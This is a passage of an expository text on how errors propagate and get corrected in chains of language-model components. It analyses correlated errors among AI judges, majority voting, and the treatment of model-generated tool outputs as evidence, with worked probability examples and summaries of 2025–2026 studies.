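Hooper also worked out something like the preface paradox in reverse. Someone who is five-sixths certain of a six-part story as a whole is 35/36 certain of any one part, because an error would probably fall on one of the others. A long report may therefore be quite likely to contain a mistake somewhere, while the gross margin it gives is still very probably right.

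Multiplying the reliabilities of each step slightly underestimates the reliability of the chain when there are only two possible answers. Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies* (1820), considers a witness who reports whether a ball drawn from an urn is black or white, and who may mistake the colour, lie, or both. If he does both, he tells the truth by accident. When he is honest 90 per cent of the time and sees correctly 90 per cent of the time, he speaks the truth with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.82 rather than 0.81. If he is instead reporting the number on one of 1,000 tickets, and each mistake or lie is equally likely to produce any of the other numbers, the extra term shrinks to about 0.00001, because a lie about a misread number will almost never give the right one.

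Errors can also cancel along a chain. Suppose each component passes on a yes-or-no answer and reverses it 2 per cent of the time. After *k* steps, the answer is right with probability (1 + 0.96^k)/2. After twenty steps this is 0.721, compared with 0.668 if errors never cancel. As the chain grows, the probability falls towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss. These figures apply if the analyst asks whether the margin has risen. If she asks what the margin is, there are many possible wrong answers, as with the 1,000 tickets, so errors rarely cancel and the simple product, 0.98^k, is nearly exact.

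### Chains that correct errors

A later component can also correct an error deliberately. A reviewing model that has the accounts may notice that a cost figure came from last year's column. Let *e* be the chance that a step turns a right result into a wrong one, and *r* the chance that it turns a wrong result into a right one. If a share *w* of results is wrong before a step, the share afterwards is

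*w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)*e*.

The share of wrong results, *w*, stops changing when each step spoils as many results as it corrects. This happens when (1 − *w*)*e* = *wr*, where *e* is the error rate and *r* is the correction rate. Solving for *w* gives *e*/(*e* + *r*). With an error rate of 0.02 and a correction rate of 0.3, *w* is 0.02/0.32, or 6.25 per cent.

| Steps | Wrong results, no correction | Wrong results, *r* = 0.3 |
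|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 6.2% |
| Long run | 100% | 6.25% |

A correction rate of 0.3 makes a large difference, even though each step misses 70 per cent of the errors it receives, because later steps can catch what earlier ones missed. But even if every step repaired every error it received, nearly 2 per cent of the final results would be wrong, because no later step can repair the last step's mistakes.

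*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of the same form for chains of language models. In the equation, the error score at each step is a fixed fraction of the previous score plus a fixed amount. The paper leaves estimating the fraction from data to future work, so its experiment does not test the equation directly.

The weakest assumption in the model is that every error is equally easy to correct. If one component cannot detect a wrong cost figure because it has no accounts to compare it with, the next component probably can't either. Suppose a quarter of new errors are of this kind, so that 0.5 per cent of results acquire one at each step. After twenty steps, these errors alone will affect about 9.5 per cent of results, more than the 6.25 per cent the simple model gives for all errors.

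### When failures fall on the same cases

The figure of 0.904 for five steps assumes that the steps fail independently. In practice, a badly scanned document may cause errors in several steps. For a given error rate per step, this overlap makes the chain more reliable, because the errors are concentrated in fewer cases. If all five steps failed on exactly the same 2 per cent of cases, the chain would be right 98 per cent of the time.

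Suppose one document in ten is a poor scan. Each step is right 89 per cent of the time on poor scans and 99 per cent on clear documents, which averages 98 per cent.

| | Clear documents | Poor scans | All documents | All documents, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 99.0% | 89.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Five steps | 95.1% | 55.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| Twenty steps | 81.8% | 9.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% |

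If the first step succeeds, the document is a little more likely to be clear, so the second step is slightly more than 98 per cent likely to succeed. The effect grows with each further success. Failures can also be negatively dependent, as when a better retriever finds longer documents that the extracting model handles badly. Multiplying the steps' success rates then overstates the chain's reliability. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, a five-step chain can succeed anywhere from 90 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on how the failures are related. For twenty steps, the range is 60 to 98 per cent.

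The average is of limited use to an analyst who can see that today's document is a poor scan, because her five-step report then has only a 56 per cent chance of being right. Clustered failures also make checking less effective, because a reviewer that performs poorly on the same scans as the extracting model will miss errors where they are most common.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. An engineer who multiplies the components' average accuracies will therefore miss this difference. One of the paper's measures captures it by running each task several times, finding the share *p* of runs that succeed, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks. An agent that always solves 80 tasks out of 100 and never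 solves the other 20 scores 1, while an agent that solves each task in 80 per cent of runs has the same accuracy but scores 0.36.

That measure describes a single agent. To find out how failures in a pipeline depend on one another, the engineer has to record which steps went wrong on each case. She can then calculate the exact rate at which every step succeeds by multiplying the steps' success rates, measuring each step only on the cases where all earlier steps succeeded. Those rates hold only for the inputs this pipeline supplies, as the reused module on Ariane 5 showed.

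### How a wrong figure becomes harder to catch

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested what happens to a wrong figure in a chain much like the analyst's. One agent extracted figures from US company filings, the next calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a report of 300 to 500 words, and the last reviewed it for consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. For 140 questions, the researchers altered 346 figures immediately after extraction, shifting dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

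Singh and Pawar describe four states that an extraction error passes through: raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible. In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of sales as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second uses that figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3 per cent, and the third attributes the rise to supply chains. The reviewer finds the reasoning sound because the report is internally consistent. Nothing in the text shows that the trend and its explanation both depend on one unchecked extraction.

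Two detectors measured this after each stage. One was OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which had to find suspicious claims without seeing the filings. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

| After which agent | GPT-4o | Comparison with correct numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writing | 53.2% | 65.0% |
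| Review | 50.9% | 67.1% |

After the review, neither detector caught 23.7 per cent of the errors, although at least one of them had caught each of those errors at an earlier stage. Singh and Pawar conclude that the chain hides errors. Part of the decline may also have a simpler explanation, which is that some of the errors the detectors "missed" had dropped out of the text along the way. In their later experiment with a different model, only 60.7 per cent of the planted errors were still present in the final report even when nobody checked anything.

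### Sceptical models and the placing of checks

One remedy is to tell a model to distrust what it receives. Singh and Pawar tested this on four models, showing them the extracted figures before any later agent had used them. Meta's Llama 3 70B caught 51 per cent of the planted errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 73 per cent, DeepSeek-V3.2 76 per cent, and Qwen3.5-397B 87 per cent. The models found most of the altered percentages, which often looked absurd, but did worse on dollar amounts. For example, $71.2 billion was a plausible but false figure for Boeing's costs, and a model could not identify the error without the filing.

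Singh and Pawar do not report how often the sceptical models rejected correct figures. This is a serious omission, because a model that rejected everything would catch every error. If 2 per cent of the figures are wrong, and a sceptic catches 87 per cent of those but also rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones, about 85 per cent of its alarms will be false, and an analyst would soon stop reading them.

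Singh and Pawar also tested where to place a check, which in this experiment was a program that compared each number with reference values. With no check, 60.7 per cent of the planted errors survived to the final report. A check at the end reduced this only to 58.4 per cent, while checks at all three handoffs reduced it to 16.2 per cent. The share of reports free of planted errors was 20 per cent with the end check and 69 per cent with a check at each handoff.

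These numbers overstate the importance of placement because the end check could detect an error but not correct it, whereas the earlier checks told the next agent which figure to use. A final check that could send the report back for revision might have done far better. A working pipeline also lacks a list of reference values, so its checks would have to find the right figure in the filing and could fail in the same way as the extracting model. In about a third of the 266 cases where the early checks intervened, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not use the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

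The results support checking early. The check after extraction caught 75.4 per cent of the errors, and all three checks together caught only 76.9 per cent. Singh and Pawar multiply the rates at which errors escaped each check, 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent, and predict that 10.6 per cent will escape all three, but 23.1 per cent did. Of the errors that got past the first check, about 94 per cent also got past the other two, compared with the 43 per cent implied by the product formula. The checks used the same program at different points, and they mostly missed the same errors. When failures cluster, multiplying the rates underestimates the reliability of a chain of working steps and overestimates that of a series of checks.

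### Whether errors grow or fade

In the experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues, errors seemed to decrease as text passed from model to model. They ran 250 chains of two models and 250 chains of three on general topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and everything that earlier models had written, and produced a new answer. The researchers split each answer into claims and scored how poorly supported each one was, from 0 to 1. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

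The models achieved part of this by saying less. The researchers tracked individual claims from one answer to the next and classed 35.2 per cent as corrected, 7.3 per cent as worse and 11.4 per cent as deleted. In 3.8 per cent of cases, the next model damaged or removed a true claim. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that first retrieved documents was more accurate than the chain, scoring 0.798 in one of the paper's tables and 0.815 in another.

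A flaw in the design makes the main result hard to interpret. The average score for GPT-5.3 is identical, to six decimal places, to the average for all first answers, and the score for Llama 3 70B is identical to the average for all third answers. Each model therefore almost certainly held the same position throughout the main experiment. The decline from first to last may show only that Llama writes better-supported answers than GPT-5.3, regardless of what comes before it. In a separate comparison of six different orders, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. Those scores are lower than GPT-5.3's 0.418 in first place, which suggests that some of the improvement is real, but the paper does not report how many runs produced them. It also mentions tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven models, but gives no results for them.

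Even so, both findings could be correct, because the two chains gave later models very different opportunities to correct an error. Jamshidi and colleagues asked about subjects on which every large model has some information, and each model could reread the question and all the earlier answers. In Singh and Pawar's chain, a later agent would have needed one company's costs for one year to correct an error, but it had neither the filing nor the original extraction. In the recovery model, *r* was probably well above zero in the first case and close to zero in the second. The analyst's pipeline is much closer to the second.

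*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that access to correct information matters. The study tested three Qwen models in six workflows: a simple sequence, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback, and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely. The questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Putting a false statement into the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

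In the second condition, the other agents still had the correct text and could often compensate for the one that did not. The effect also depended on the workflow. With a shared false statement, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in the mesh but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in the feedback loop. An error in the analyst's extracting model starts in one component, but it acts like a shared false statement because every later component works from the figure that model returns.

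### Predicting the whole from the parts

If an engineer could predict a pipeline's errors from tests of its components, she would not have to retest the whole system after every change. Yu and colleagues tried to make such predictions without assuming that every result is either right or wrong. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and had another model score how much each agent's input and output differed between the runs. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a difference in its input.

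The prediction for the whole system is calculated by multiplying these strengths along each path and adding the results. For example, if one agent passes on 0.8 of a difference and the next passes on 0.5 of what it receives, the path carries 0.4. If a second path to the final answer carries 0.3, the total is 0.7. The actual method tracks four kinds of error, including factual errors and irrelevance, and accounts for one kind turning into another, so it uses matrices instead of single numbers.

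The method ranked conditions well by the size of their effects. Yu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between its predictions and the measured effects, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. A simpler method that related the planted error directly to the final answer, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. But the method was hardly better than the simpler one at predicting how large the effects were, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. An engineer could use it to decide which of two workflows is more vulnerable, but not to tell an analyst how often the reports will be wrong.

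The ranking is also useful for repairs. In another test, the researchers disabled some of the agents and let each method restore only one. Accuracy was about 0.17 with the agents disabled and 0.31 after restoring the agent their method selected, close to the intact system's 0.32.

The high correlation warrants caution. The researchers told the model that scored the differences which error they had planted, and instructed it to ignore this information. If the information shifted its scores for the agents and for the final answers in the same direction, the two would agree more closely than they should. The agents were also all Qwen models, and the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas.

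Singh and Pawar are more confident about prediction. They offer their product formula for linear chains of any length and use it to estimate that 8 to 12 per cent of errors would survive in a chain of six agents with checks. They tested the formula only on their own four-agent chain, where it predicted that 10.6 per cent of errors would survive, about a third below the measured 16.2 per cent.

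## What a tool or a second model adds to the case for an answer

Designers often let a model query a database, run code or ask another model because they expect this to make the answer better supported, but each added component is another step that can fail. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that some of this support is illusory. In one of their examples, a medical agent sends a patient's symptoms to an "expert" tool, which replies that the patient has pneumonia and should take amoxicillin. The tool is another language model, and its diagnosis is a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65. The agent's software nevertheless records the reply as an observation, as it would a database result, and the agent may then state the diagnosis as fact.

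### The laundering argument

Romanchuk and Bondar use "warrant" for a chain of admissible inferences that links a claim to observations. A step in a system increases a claim's warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule of inference, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Semantic laundering occurs when a claim with weak warrant crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and without any such step comes out with strong warrant. Since the warrant itself cannot become strong that way, "strong warrant" here has to mean warrant that the system treats as strong.

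They divide tools into three classes:

| Class | What it returns | Examples | Can its output count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | The state of the outside world | Database queries, sensors | Yes |
| Computation | A fixed transformation of existing observations | Sorting, filtering | Yes |
| Generator | New claims | Language models | No |

In the running example, the retriever is an observer and the code tool a computation. The extracting, writing and reviewing models are all generators.

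Romanchuk and Bondar claim that circular justification is inevitable in any system that meets three assumptions:

1. The system treats the outputs of the agent and its tools as the same type of claim, and as interchangeable.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, whatever the tool's class.
3. It gives each claim a status, such as "assert" or "refuse", and claims generated by a language model may influence that status.

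Suppose one model makes a claim and a second model, wrapped as a tool, assesses it. The assessment counts as an observation under the second assumption, so under the third it can help decide the status of the original claim. One generated claim then affects the status of another, which Romanchuk and Bondar call circular. They think a better second model would not help, because it would still only generate claims. They limit the result to what they regard as the dominant design. It does not apply to a system that labels its tools by class and keeps generated claims out of its observations.

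### Whether influence is circular

The first assumption does not by itself make the argument circular. An argument is circular when the support for a claim depends on the claim itself. A court may treat two witnesses' statements about a road accident as the same type of evidence, but one can still support the other without circularity. The second model in the proof receives the first model's claim, just as an auditor reads the accounts she is auditing. Her opinion would be circular only if she accepted the figures because the accounts contained them.

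The reviewing model in the running example nearly does this, because without the accounts it has to take the cost of sales as given. If the firm gave it the accounts, its check would no longer be circular, although the reviewer would still be a generator.

The second assumption is partly a claim about how existing software behaves. Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code adds the second model's reply to the conversation under the label "tool", but no line of the code raises the reply's status. Whether a model trusts a sentence more under that label depends on its training, which an experiment could test. Romanchuk and Bondar report no experiment and say that their theorem needs none. They are right about the theorem, but the claim that common systems satisfy its assumptions does need one.

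The third assumption is only that generated claims *may influence* a claim's status, but the proof treats the status as "determined" by one. A reviewing model that can block a report but never approve one has influence, yet it cannot make any claim look better supported than it is. Even a reviewer that can raise a claim's status does no harm if it raises it only as much as its opinion justifies. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a model's opinion can give a claim any support.

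### When a model's output is evidence

In probability theory, an observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose 90 per cent of the pipeline's drafts are right, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the reviewing model passes 98 per cent of correct drafts and 70 per cent of wrong ones. A pass multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two rates, 1.4, which raises them to 12.6 to 1, a probability of about 93 per cent. If the reviewer had the accounts and passed only 14 per cent of wrong drafts, the ratio would be 7 and a pass would raise the probability to about 98 per cent. A reviewer that passed every draft would have a ratio of 1, so its approval would leave the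 odds unchanged.

By this test, a language model can provide evidence. The software has observed that the expert tool returned "pneumonia." If tests show that the tool returns this diagnosis far more often for patients with pneumonia than for those without it, its reply supports the diagnosis.

Romanchuk and Bondar cannot easily accept this. They exclude random generation from the validated rules, and their recommended code rates every generated claim as weak. They add that even an ideal language model would produce claims, not observations. So a claim from a model that has produced ten thousand correct margins would get the same rating as a claim from a model that is usually wrong. Any reliabilist would reject this. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that they set aside the quality of the component that produced a claim, but they adopt this as a requirement on system design without arguing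 for it.

The likelihood ratio has to take account of what the analyst already knows. If a second model always repeats the first, its answer might be good evidence on its own but adds no evidence once she has the first answer. The ratio should therefore compare how often the second model agrees when the first is right with how often it agrees when the first is wrong.

### Whether databases and code deserve their exemption

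A database query shows what the database contains, but whether the entries are true depends on how they got there. Suppose the analyst's firm saves the margins from its reports for other staff to look up. If the extracting model misread a table last month, a query this month returns the wrong margin, which then counts as an observation. The error has been laundered through a tool that the scheme exempts. Similarly, when Rajpurohit and colleagues' prototype presented AMD's figures as NVIDIA's, the error came from a stored file, not from a language model.

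Romanchuk and Bondar's code offers some protection, because it rates an observer's result as strong only if the result is "confirmed". They do not explain how anyone would confirm it. Also, if a language model wrote the query, the database can return a correct answer to a different question from the one intended.

Code has a similar weakness. The division in the running example is exact, but one of its inputs is a cost figure from the extracting model, which is a generator. If a computation counts as an observation only when it starts from observations, the resulting margin does not count as one. The system would therefore have to label each result, not just each tool, and rate it no higher than the weakest input it depends on.

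Some tools also fit none of the classes well. A program that turns a scanned page into text is a generator, since it is a statistical model that sometimes guesses a digit, but people use it to observe what is on the page. The extracting model does much the same with tables. For both, the error rate on pages like the one being read is more informative than the class.

### The channel is not a ground

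The channel through which a claim arrives is not itself a reason to believe it. If the same model, given the same page, returns "$120 million" once as a chat message and once as the result of a function named "accounts_lookup", the analyst has the same evidence both times. Likewise, if one model writes that another's analysis is correct and the software changes the claim's status to "validated", the new status supports the claim only as much as the second model's likelihood ratio does.

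A channel can still be a useful sign of where a claim came from. If the firm allows only audited figures into a database, its staff have good reason to trust query results more than chat messages. But they have that reason only because of the firm's rule, and they lose it once somebody lets a language model write to the database.

Romanchuk and Bondar want systems to replace warrant based on the channel with "content-based" warrant. Their replacement also ignores the content, because it assigns warrant by class of tool. It is still an improvement, because it prevents a language model from gaining authority by being called a tool.

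### What independent agreement would be worth

The usual reason for consulting several models is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives its conditions as an odd number of independent voters who choose between two answers, each with the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three voters, 90 per cent with nine, and 95 per cent with fifteen.

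Votes are independent here if, for a given right answer, one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Each vote for an answer then multiplies the odds that it is right by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the chance that a voter is right and *q* the chance that it is wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the probability that *K* advisers who all agree are right as 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*K*). For three advisers who are each 90 per cent accurate, that is 99.9 per cent.

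Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin counts. If fourteen advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, split eight to six, the majority is right 84.5 per cent of the time, the same as if only two advisers had voted and agreed.

Sasahara and colleagues also show that good independent advisers often disagree. With twenty advisers at 90 per cent accuracy, the majority is almost certain to be right, but about 61 per cent of the time at least two advisers will be on each side. This is normal, though a user may find it unsettling. If twenty such models almost never split, the questions may be easy, or the models may be making the same mistakes.

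### What happens when two judges share errors

The correlation between two judges' errors, written ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. If each is wrong with probability *q*, both are wrong with probability

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

Two judges who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time are both wrong 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, the figure is 0.01 + 0.21 × 0.09, or about 2.9 per cent. The table covers only questions with two possible answers, so judges who are both wrong also agree.

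| Error correlation | Both wrong | Factor by which the second judge's agreement multiplies the odds | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0 | 98.8% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 3.2 | 96.6% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 1.6 | 93.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0 | 90.0% |

If the two judges' errors were independent, the second would miss 10 per cent of the first's errors. Even a correlation of 0.21 raises that to 29 per cent, and a correlation of 0.56 raises it to 60 per cent. A firm that assumed independence would expect one agreed answer in 82 to be wrong, but the true figure would be one in 30 at the lower correlation and one in 15 at the higher.

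### Why ten judges can count as three or four

The same reasoning extends to larger panels. Let *n* judges each have an error indicator, which is 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Call the variance of each indicator *v*. Each pair of judges then has a covariance of ρ*v*, and there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the total number of errors is

*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ*v*.

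Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's average error, which is (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). A panel of *m* independent judges would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, the effective number is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. As *n* grows, the effective number rises towards a limit of 1/ρ, about 4.9 here, so even a thousand such judges would count as fewer than five independent ones.

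*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula to work on correlated voting by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. The paper also found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 when one model answers the same question repeatedly. Ten answers then count as about 1.7 independent answers at the lower correlation and 1.03 at the higher. With enough repetitions, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, and if that answer is wrong, further repetitions only make it look more secure.

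Condorcet's guarantee of near-certainty therefore does not hold. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), even a very large committee still has some chance of error if its members' mistakes are positively correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends examining the models' reasoning instead of only counting their answers.

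The effective number measures how much a panel's average error varies but does not predict how often the majority will be right. It also depends on the average correlation between votes, which can hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, showed this by reversing the reference answers on questions where judges with a known bias already favoured the other response. The majority was wrong on nearly all of these questions, yet the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

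### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. The average was 60 per cent on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent, and 42 per cent on the second, where it would give 13 per cent.

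Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the correlation ρ in the formulas above measures how often both are wrong on the same case. An analyst who compares two extracted cost figures needs to know both, because she would at least notice a problem if the two wrong figures differed. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, a limit of the measure that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The analyst still faces the risk of shared errors, because the figure in last year's column is a plausible wrong answer for every model that reads the accounts.

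Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on errors more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for testing others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because shared mistakes counted as correct. A supplier that tests its pipeline against a stronger model's answers may therefore overstate the pipeline's accuracy.

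Hossain and colleagues measured ρ directly. They asked five small open models to choose the better of two responses, using two styles of question, and treated each combination of model and style as a separate judge. On the 1,133 pairs of responses that all ten judges had judged, the average error correlation was 0.206 and the effective number of independent judges was 3.51. On two other sets of questions, the effective numbers were 3.36 and 2.89.

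They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, on 400 of the pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A second opinion from another leading company's model may therefore add less than a firm expects, although the most accurate judges also leave fewer errors to catch.

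### When a vote does worse than its best member

Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

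Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of questions. The vote did not beat the best member on any set by more than 0.2 points, a difference within the noise. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same when it tested 15 models, without internet access, on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

| Panel | Questions | Best single model | Majority vote |
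|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 models | Implication between sentences, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, 9 models | Implication between sentences, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, 9 models | Choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help and that improving reliability requires better models or authoritative sources.

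The first part of that conclusion is too strong. The 15 models' accuracy ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent and averaged about 75, so the vote did nearly ten points better than the average model. It lost to the best model partly because the weakest model's vote counted as much as the strongest's. To rely on the best model instead, a user has to know which one it is before seeing the answers, and Manrique and colleagues learned that only from the test. Still, shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy considerably, since 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

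The answers these studies treat as correct are also open to question. Two of the ten hardest legal questions referred to a resolution that the models did not receive, and another contained a contradiction. In Kohli's test, nine models that disagree with the human majority may share a way of reading sentences rather than a mistake. Such cases make errors look more correlated than they are. They probably don't account for all the correlation, because Manrique and colleagues found only a few defective items.

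### A different design with the same errors

A different type of program might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared these with three ordinary language models, which reason before they answer, on 5,003 judgements that all had human ratings. The judgements included whether a chemistry answer met a marking criterion and how well a learner's essay was written.

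They then took Jev's 84 most confident errors and checked the three language models' answers to the same questions. Of the 252 answers, 242 (96.0 per cent) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the models' errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50.3 per cent would have done so, given each model's general tendency to give that wrong answer. For the Decider, the observed figure was 86.5 per cent and the expected figure 47.9 per cent.

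These results undermine a common way of saving money, in which a cheap model answers everything and passes only its uncertain cases to an expensive one. This arrangement cut costs on most of the test sets, but it can be more accurate than the expensive model alone only if the cheap model keeps and correctly answers some cases that the expensive model would have gotten wrong. With the three language models as the second stage, it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight. Having the judges vote was no more accurate than using the most accurate judge alone.

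Rao and Callison-Burch can't say why the errors were so similar. The human raters sometimes disagreed, which may explain many of the confident "errors". The raters also worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while all the machines used the same rewritten criteria. If those criteria left out a convention that the raters followed, every machine would have missed it, whatever its design. The Decider was also trained partly on labels generated by an OpenAI model.

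### What makes a check more independent

The most direct way to improve the check is to give it different data. A second model that reads the document the retriever found may catch a misread digit, but it cannot discover that the document is from the wrong year unless it searches for the accounts itself. Different inputs help even when the model is the same. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers at city council meetings in three ways, giving it different examples or amounts of context. The majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three methods alone. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each method's errors were made by that method alone, so most were still shared.

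The second model should also answer before it sees the first model's result. *Bridging Dependence* describes a standard way to represent dependence among voters, in which an "opinion leader" influences how the others vote. A draft report can influence a reviewing model in the same way. The firm can remove this source of dependence by having two models extract the cost of sales separately and comparing the figures with ordinary code, but any dependence that comes from similar training remains.

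Choosing dissimilar models can reduce the remaining correlation between errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a leading model and a small open one had an average error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.88 to 3.83. But this larger panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent without the small models. An independent judge that is right 65 per cent of the time provides some evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, but its vote should count for less than that of a judge that is right 92 per cent of the time, whose ratio is 11.5.

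Checking an answer with a different method can do more than checking it with a different model. If the accounts also print gross profit, ordinary code can test whether it equals revenue minus cost of sales. In the running example, gross profit is $80 million. If the extracting model pairs this year's revenue of $200 million with last year's cost of $108 million, the difference is $92 million and the test fails. The test doesn't depend on whether the resulting 46 per cent margin looks plausible. But if the retriever fetched last year's accounts, all three figures would come from the same wrong year and the test would pass. For questions that can be stated mathematically, a program that checks a formal proof is an extreme case of a different method.

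Checking an answer against the world is the most independent test, because what happens does not depend on what any model learned in training. If a model writes code, someone can run it. Waiting to see whether a manufacturer defaults tests a prediction just as independently, but by then the answer may be of little use. For the margin, the most direct evidence the analyst can get is the manufacturer's own records, which an auditor can compare with deliveries and bank statements.

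Whether it adds a tool or a second model, the firm can measure independence only on cases where it knows the right answer. It should count how many of the first component's errors the second one also misses. This takes many cases. If the pipeline is wrong 4 per cent of the time, 100 checked reports will contain about four errors, too few to tell whether the second component misses a third of the errors or two thirds. The firm could plant errors to get a larger sample, but planted errors may be easier to notice than the pipeline's own.

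## When a receiving component should keep its own judgement

A component can reject a result without verifying it. The reviewing model in the running example cannot verify the cost of sales because it does not have the accounts, but it can reject a draft that gives the gross margin as 400 per cent. To do this, it needs its own judgement, which here means the answer it would give without the result it received and the probability it would assign to that answer.

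### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, or reason that weakens a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the grounds for the belief don't support it, whether or not it is true. Suppose someone sees objects on an assembly line that look red, then learns that a red light is shining on them. This is an undercutting defeater, because the objects may well be red but their appearance is no longer evidence that they are.

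Suppose the draft gives a margin of 46 per cent. If the reviewing model also receives the chief executive's letter to shareholders, which puts the margin at 40 per cent, the letter rebuts the draft. If it instead receives a notice that the supplier replaced the retriever overnight, the notice undercuts the draft. The notice is not evidence for 40 per cent or any other figure, so the reviewer should become less confident in 46 per cent without adopting another figure. The supplier could defeat the notice by showing that the new retriever found the right accounts in 200 test cases.

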